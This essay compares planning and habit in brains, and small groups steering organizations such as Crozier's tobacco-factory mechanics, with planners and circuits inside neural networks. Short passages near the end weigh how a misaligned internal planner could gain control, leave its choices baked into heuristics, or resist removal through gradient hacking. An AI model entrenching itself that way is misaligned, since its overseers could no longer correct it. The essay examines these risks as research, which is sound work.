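People can do the lever test too, but a single change of value gives only one measurement. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game that repeats the test on every round. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. Each round began with a choice between two options, A and B. A led to one screen (pink, say) 70% of the time and to another (blue) 30% of the time. For B, these odds were reversed. Each screen offered a second choice, between two options that might pay money. The chances of payment drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning.

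Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by an unlikely transition, and wins. A stored value for A goes up, so a habit favors A again. A planner favors B, because B is the more reliable way back to blue. The two kinds of control predict different choices only after unlikely transitions:

| Previous round | Stored values favor | Planning favors |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | same option | same option |
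| Unlikely transition, win | same option | other option |
| Usual transition, no win | other option | other option |
| Unlikely transition, no win | other option | same option |

On average, players showed effects of both stored values and planning. The effect of stored values was clear in 14 of the 17 players, the effect of planning in 10, and both in 7.

### Adding two preferences

To describe such a mixture, researchers fit a weighted average to each person's choices. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, give it in a form equivalent to

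*Q* = *w* · *Q*(planning) + (1 − *w*) · *Q*(habit).

Here *Q* is the value of an action and *w* is the weight on planning, between 0 and 1. In the 2011 experiment the median *w* was 0.39. Suppose *w* is 0.3 and the planner's value for going left is 4 points higher than its value for going right.

| Habit's lead for right | Planner's weighted lead for left | Habit's weighted lead for right | Result |
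|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | left, by 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | right, by 0.2 |

The planner has less than a third of the weight but still determines which option has the higher value as long as the habit's lead is below about 1.7. The model then multiplies the values by a factor β, which sets how consistently the person picks the higher-valued option, and converts the results to probabilities as a network does with logits. If β is 1, the chance of going left is 62% in the top row and 45% in the bottom one.

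The strength of the planner's preference matters here because the formula averages the two systems' preferences. Under the rule that the more certain system takes control, a lead of 4 points counts in full or not at all. Daw, Niv and Dayan note that a softer rule, which weights each system by its certainty, is also possible. Only with averaging could a planner that is usually outweighed still decide the few choices where its preference is strong.

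The weight also depends on how much reward planning brings. Kool and colleagues simulated the two-step task with many values of *w* and found that simulated players who planned more earned no more money. One reason is that the first choice has little effect on the chance of winning. If the best option on the blue screen is 10 percentage points more likely to pay than the best one on the pink screen, choosing B over A raises that chance by only (0.7 − 0.3) × 10 = 4 points. When Kool and colleagues redesigned the task so that planning earned more money, people relied on it more. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, also conclude that the demands of the environment guide the balance between planning and habit.

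### Looking for the arbiter

In 2014, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty looked for the mechanism that sets the balance between planning and habit. In their game, people moved through virtual rooms to collect colored coins, while the researchers varied which colors were worth money and how reliably a move led to a given room. Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* describes the model that best fitted the choices and brain scans. The model estimates each system's reliability from how far its predictions differ from what happens, and gives more control to the more reliable system. Activity in two areas at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, matched these estimates.

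The connection between the arbitrating area and the posterior putamen, part of the habit system, changed with the relative reliability of the planning and habit systems. The researchers found no such change in connections to the planning areas. O'Doherty therefore suggested that habit may be the default, and that the brain lets planning take over by inhibiting the habit system. If so, a planner wouldn't need a stronger signal to take control, because the arbiter would weaken the habit system.

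Brain scans can't establish that these areas control the balance. In *Causal role of the inferolateral prefrontal cortex*, Bogdanov, Timmermann and colleagues (2018) used magnetic pulses to inhibit the site that Lee's study had identified. Participants learned which button to press for each picture of a fruit, then had to stop pressing when the outcome lost its value. Inhibition left learning intact but doubled the rate of mistaken presses. Stimulation meant to excite the area had no benefit. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't measure arbitration directly, so the pulses could have impaired planning itself.

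That alternative is plausible, because disrupting an area associated with planning has a similar effect. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013), 25 people played the two-step task after pulses to different parts of the head. Compared with pulses to the top of the head, pulses to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduced planning but had no significant effect on habit. However, planning did not differ significantly between pulses to the right and pulses to the corresponding area on the left.

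Experiments on rodents suggest another possible arbiter, the infralimbic cortex. Inactivating it in extensively trained rats makes them sensitive to the value of the food again. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, inhibited the area in mice only at the moment of each press, and habitual mice again responded to a change in the link between pressing and reward. But the area may just be part of the habit system, since weakening a habit would also let planning guide behavior. In either case, the rats' knowledge of what the lever produced had survived a long period in which it hardly affected their behavior, so a planner that loses control doesn't necessarily disappear.

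If a brain area arbitrates between two systems, damage to it should leave both working but make the brain worse at using the right one for the situation. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) comes closer to showing this in monkeys. In the paper's models of the monkeys' choices, animals with amygdala damage shifted toward the right learning system no faster than away from it. But one system learned about objects and the other about movements, and neither was a planner. Other areas seem to serve both planning and habit. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026), stimulating the left premotor cortex improved people's accuracy both at practiced responses and at overriding them.

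### How planning can train habits

Planning and habit compete to choose the next action, but planning may also help to train habits. Daw, Gershman and colleagues suggested this after their 2011 brain scans measured a signal in the ventral striatum. The signal reflects the difference between the reward a person expected and the reward that arrived, and the brain can use it to update stored values. Researchers had attributed it to the habit system, but the study found that the expectations behind it came partly from planning, in proportions that matched each person's choices. If planning does train habits, the brain could store a planner's recommendation and later act on it without planning again.

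Computer scientists use the same idea in algorithms called Dyna, which replay past experience between decisions and update stored values from it. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, provided behavioral evidence that people also revalue earlier choices offline, and questioned the view that the two systems compete. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018), 24 people played a thief who chose which buildings to rob. They learned a route to the money, then found that the rewards at the end had changed, and then returned to the start. The study concludes that replaying memories between these phases helps people change their route.

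In the example with left and right, the planner favors left by 4 points and the habit favors right by 2. If each replay moves the habit's preference 10% of the way toward the planner's, one replay reduces the habit's lead for right to 1.4. With *w* at 0.3, the combined values now favor left by 0.22. After four replays the habit favors left on its own, so the choice would stay the same even if the planner's weight fell to zero.

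An experimenter who disabled the planner at that point would see no effect and might conclude that it had no influence. The loss would show only when circumstances changed and the stored values went out of date. It is still uncertain how often people's choices work this way. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) found signs of such training in people's ratings of the options' value, but not in their choices.

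### Doubts about the two systems

The evidence for habits in the two-step task may partly come from people misunderstanding the rules. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) found that people given more detailed instructions planned most of their choices, and that stored values had little simple influence on them. An earlier poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes two versions of the task, played by 21 and 24 people, that used a story about magic carpets or spaceships to explain the unlikely transitions.

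A planner with the wrong model can make the same choices as a habit. Suppose a player believes that each option now leads wherever it led last time. If the player chooses A, lands on blue and wins, they choose A again to return to blue. If they land on blue and lose, they avoid A. These choices match the table's column for stored values, even though the player planned all of them.

The opposite error is also possible. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) reports that people can know a task's structure without using it to choose. Estimates of *w* also vary between studies. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) found an average of 0.63 in a study of alcohol use disorder. A figure such as 39% therefore describes particular people in a particular game,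 and there is no reason to expect a similar figure elsewhere.

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, object to the division itself. To plan, a person must identify a goal, search a model for a route to it and carry out the plan. If any of these steps fails, the behavior can look habitual. Conversely, stored values combined with a good working memory can look like planning. The two kinds of control may also share components, such as the one that judges how good an outcome is. A planner can also combine them to save effort, by searching a few steps ahead and using stored values from there. Habits are also not simply model-free control, since measures of the two have proved hard to relate.

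These objections weaken the case for two separate modules more than the case for two kinds of influence. The lesion results in rats don't depend on the two-step task, and they show that damage to different brain areas can shift behavior toward either planning or habit.

### How far the comparison with networks goes

Brains make it more plausible that a planner and a large set of habits can coexist, and that control can pass between them. Networks show some of the same behavior, as when Leela's last layer overrides look-ahead or a single feature triggers reasoning in a language model. But nobody has shown that a network contains an arbiter that tracks how reliable its planner is.

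An arbiter like the one in Lee's model also wouldn't protect against a planner with a bad goal. The planner's share of control depends on how well it predicts what will happen next, such as which room a move leads to, and not on whether the result is desirable. A misaligned planner with an accurate model of the world would therefore get more control. Brain research offers little evidence about this case because its theories mostly assume that planning and habit serve the same rewards.

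A brain can also update its habits while it is in use, whereas a network's weights normally stay fixed after training. A planner inside a deployed network can't retrain the heuristics around it, but it could have shaped them during reinforcement learning, when its actions influenced the training data. If it did, deleting the planner after training could leave many of its choices in place as heuristics.

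The physicist turned AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes divides the brain differently. In his account, as presented in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and striatum, belongs to a learning subsystem that starts out knowing nothing. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering subsystem. According to Byrnes's *Big picture of motivation*, genes wire most of the steering subsystem directly, and it carries out innate instincts and reactions. Through it, hunger and pain can influence what the much larger learning subsystem comes to pursue.

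Here a small part of the brain, the steering subsystem, steers a larger one, the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem works mostly by fixed reactions. The areas that Daw, Niv and Dayan associate with planning and with habit both lie in the learning subsystem, so the planner is in the part being steered. The steering subsystem's closest counterpart in AI is the reward that developers use in training, which normally lies outside the network.

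Developers could also build a steering subsystem into a network. *Steering subsystems* argues that adding one to a language model might make the model rapidly and dangerously more capable, but that aligning the subsystem would be somewhat simpler than aligning the whole system. This advantage holds only if the rest of the system keeps serving the subsystem's purpose. Wei Dai's example of birth control shows that human planning doesn't always serve such a purpose.

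## What do small units that steer large organizations show?

Small groups can also steer organizations whose members mostly follow rules and routines. The best-known case comes from the French state's tobacco factories, which the sociologist Michel Crozier started to survey in 1956 (Musselin, *Michel Crozier*, 2024) and describes in *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964).

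### The mechanics in the tobacco factories

Rules covered almost everything in these factories. Workers got their posts by seniority. The director could not hire, dismiss or promote anyone, and workers usually knew in advance what the director would decide. One worker told the researchers that the factory ran on habit and would probably keep running if everybody left.

A workshop had a foreman, 60 to 130 production workers and about a dozen maintenance mechanics, most of whom looked after three machines each. The machines often broke down because the raw material varied, and no rule could predict when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. If a machine was stopped for more than an hour and a half, its operators had to make up the lost output. After longer stoppages, they might have to do unpopular work for lower pay. Only the mechanics could repair the machines, and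 nobody else in the workshop knew enough to check their work. The foreman had no authority over them because they reported to the factory's technical engineer.

The mechanics therefore had a power that appeared nowhere in the rules. "We depend on them," one production worker said. In the workshops where stoppages mattered most, only 33% of 92 production workers thought the mechanics repaired machines as fast as they could, and 55% said it depended on the mechanic. The mechanics also led the union branches in practice, so their influence went beyond repairs. Yet when Crozier asked production workers whose job mattered most to running the factory, only 2% named the mechanics, while 29% named the director.

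Crozier concludes in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a later chapter of the book, that people who control a source of uncertainty have power over those it affects, and that they have more power when everything else is predictable. Stricter rules elsewhere in an organization can therefore make its remaining experts more independent.

But the mechanics' power had limits. They didn't set the factory's output, their position had no official standing, and other groups contested it. Crozier notes that other factories in France and abroad handled similar breakdowns much better, so the mechanics' power came from both the machines and how the organization worked.

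Better planning could have reduced that power. Chatzis's *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)* describes how French engineers tried to prevent breakdowns through regular inspections and a logbook for each machine. At a 1949 conference, one engineer estimated that well-organized American firms used 80% of their maintenance staff for prevention, while even the most advanced French firms used about 20%.

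Crozier's evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers underestimated the mechanics' importance when they designed the survey, so they couldn't compare the small groups of workers who depended on different mechanics. Some of the interpretation is also hard to refute. Machine operators, who dealt with the mechanics directly, criticized them less than coworkers who didn't. Among operators, 5% said that the mechanics made no effort, compared with 25% of the others. Crozier concludes that the operators held back complaints because they depended on the mechanics, but more complaints could also have counted as evidence of dependence.

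### Which departments have the most power?

A group at the University of Alberta turned Crozier's idea into a theory that researchers could test. Hickson, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, recalls learning of the idea from a textbook footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, look for the sources of power in the way an organization divides its work among departments. According to the theory, a department's power depends on a combination of three conditions:

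- **Coping with uncertainty.** The department deals with unpredictable events that would otherwise disrupt others. A sales department might do this by securing steady orders.
- **Being hard to replace.** Nobody else can easily do the same job.
- **Centrality.** Many other departments depend on its work, or its absence would quickly stop the organization's main activity.

The mechanics met all three conditions. The production workers faced just as many breakdowns but couldn't fix them, so they faced uncertainty without coping with it.

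Hinings, Hickson and colleagues (1974), in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power*, tested the theory on 28 departments in small breweries and packaging factories. They chose these organizations because they all had the same simple set of departments, and they measured power and its possible sources in several ways. Coping with uncertainty was most closely associated with power, as Crozier's account would suggest. But 28 departments is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't show which came first, since a department that is already powerful may be able to claim the work that others depend on.

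Later results were weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, studied 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. In this version, the strength of the link between the three conditions and power depends on how far a department controls what others depend on. *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, by Clegg, makes the more basic objection that strategic contingencies theory doesn't escape a criticism made of earlier theories of its type, that they neglect how people in organizations actually gain and use power.

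### When a few votes decide

Voting is a simpler case because a small unit's power can be calculated. Suppose a committee has three members with 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two members can pass it together, and none can pass it alone. Each member is therefore decisive whenever the other two disagree, so the member with 2 votes is decisive as often as either of the others. Banzhaf power measures this by counting the combinations of other members' votes in which a member can change the result.

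| Votes held | Votes needed | How often each member is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 51 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 49, 49, 2 | 52 | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 51, 47, 2 | 51 | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The smallest member has 2 votes in every row, but it loses all its power if the threshold rises by one vote or if two votes move from one large member to the other.

The calculation treats all combinations of votes as equally likely. If the two members with 49 votes each agree on 90% of proposals, the member with 2 votes decides only the other 10%. Similarly, a circuit that adds only a little to the logits can change the output when the top logits are nearly tied, but rarely otherwise.

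Large electorates can give a small group even more influence. In 1946 Lionel Penrose analyzed the influence of a bloc that always votes together when everyone else votes at random. Suppose a million voters each toss a coin. Their votes mostly cancel, as random errors do over a long task, and the typical margin between yes and no is the square root of a million, or 1,000 votes. A bloc of 2,000 is twice that size, so it wins about 98% of the time with only 0.2% of the votes.

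The bloc needed to control a vote grows much more slowly than the electorate. Among 10,000 random voters, a bloc needs 200 votes, or 2%, for the same success rate. If the components of a network voted independently, a circuit with a given small share of the votes would control a large network more easily than a small one.

But the result depends heavily on the coin tosses. Even a slight tendency that voters share can outweigh the bloc:

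| How the other million voters behave | Bloc of 2,000 gets its way |
|---|---|
| Each supports or opposes with equal probability | 98% |
| Each has a 50.1% chance of opposing the bloc | 50% |
| Each has a 50.2% chance of opposing the bloc | 2% |
| All share a lean that typically varies by 1 percentage point from vote to vote | 54% |

In the last row, the shared lean typically shifts the margin by 20,000 votes, ten times the size of the bloc. The components of a network are probably more like these voters than like coin tossers, because they respond to the same input and many of them take one another's outputs as input. So the calculation gives little reason to expect a tiny circuit to dominate a network unless the other components are almost perfectly balanced.

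### Committed minorities, party leaders and regulators

A small group can also steer a larger one by changing what the other members do, whereas Penrose's bloc doesn't change anyone's mind. In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large such a minority has to be. They formed ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people. In each round, pairs of people looked at a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. After a group had settled on a name, participants working for the researchers started to use a different one and never gave way. The new name usually failed to spread when these participants made up less than a quarter of the group, and usually took over when they made up a quarter or more.

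In the model behind the experiment, the threshold depends on how many past rounds people take into account, so 25% isn't a general law. The players also had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas people often have strong reasons to keep a custom. And a quarter is a large share compared with a circuit that uses 1% of a network.

The minority in Centola's experiment won because the other players adapted to it. During a single pass through a network, later components respond to a circuit's output, but they can't learn to adapt to it because their weights don't change. They can adapt during training, but training also changes a circuit that raises the error, whereas Centola's planted participants stuck to their choice regardless of the penalty.

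In a study of socialist parties from the early twentieth century, Robert Michels argued that mass organizations need permanent officials, and that this minority ends up ruling the members. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. The printers' union in the United States is a well-known counterexample. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman reported in *Union Democracy* (1956) that two organized parties competed for its leadership and that members regularly voted leaders out. Competition can therefore check the tendency toward rule by a few. Crozier adds that pessimists such as Michels had a crude view of motivation, in which people simply submit to rules, when in practice subordinates use the same rules to protect themselves.

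A small group can also steer an organization from outside. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often gain control of the agencies that regulate them. One decision about fares may gain or lose an airline millions but each passenger only a few dollars, so passengers take little notice. Groups with such concentrated interests have an advantage, but they don't always win. The United States deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 even though much of both industries opposed it.

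### Mechanics and circuits

AI safety researchers have compared optimizing parts with people in organizations, but only loosely. Wentworth's essay on demons does this with managers, and Taylor does it with a tree of subagents, but neither applies Crozier's analysis or the three conditions from Hickson and colleagues.

The conditions do suggest what researchers could measure in a network that contains a planner:

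| Condition | In the tobacco factories | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Copes with uncertainty | Mechanics end breakdowns that no rule can predict | Removing the planner does most harm on inputs where the heuristics fail |
| Hard to replace | Nobody else can repair the machines | Other components restore little of the lost effect |
| Central | A stopped machine affects a whole team | Changing the planner's activity changes what many later components do |

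A planner might well meet the first condition. If training turns common situations into heuristics, the planner would matter mainly in unusual ones, much as the mechanics mattered mainly when a machine stopped. But this wouldn't be enough to give it control, because later layers could override its choice, whereas nobody could reject the mechanics' repairs. In Leela, for example, the last layer sometimes overrides a winning move that look-ahead has found.

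A component that meets the other two conditions may still not steer anything. Llama-7B's super weight meets both, but changing it only makes the model better or worse. The mechanics, by contrast, could choose which operators to help quickly and which to keep waiting, so they could reward those who treated them well.

A circuit normally lacks that choice. Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, describe uncertainty as the basic resource in bargaining, because a social problem leaves people some freedom in how they deal with it. They consider it a fallacy to compare human organizations with self-regulating devices. A trained circuit is much closer to such a device. Its weights are fixed, so the same input and activity in earlier layers produce the same response. It can respond differently to different situations, but it can't threaten to work more slowly unless training has produced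 a mechanism for doing so.

As Musselin explains, the strategies that Crozier attributed to people are rarely conscious, so conscious intention isn't the main difference between the mechanics and a circuit. Researchers reconstruct these strategies from what people do, given their constraints and resources, and could in principle describe a circuit's behavior in the same way. But the mechanics could also change their behavior when their circumstances changed, and describing a circuit's past behavior as a strategy doesn't give the circuit that ability.

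Units in organizations can also protect their positions, for example by recruiting allies or refusing to train a replacement. Crozier reports that some mechanics tried to form their own union, and that the threat of a split helped keep the production workers on their side. A circuit in a neural network can resist removal only if training has left it a way to do so, and whether that could happen is the unresolved question about gradient hacking.

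Training also differs from the management of the tobacco factories, where errors seldom led to corrections. Crozier calls an organization bureaucratic if it can't learn from its mistakes. He argues that failures there produce demands for more rules, which can increase the experts' power. Gradient descent corrects a network at every step, which makes a position like the mechanics' harder to keep.

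A deployed network with fixed weights fits Crozier's definition better. It can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, and its developers have to change it from outside. Crozier argues that bureaucratic organizations also change this way, when leaders at the top impose reforms on everyone after long periods of stability.
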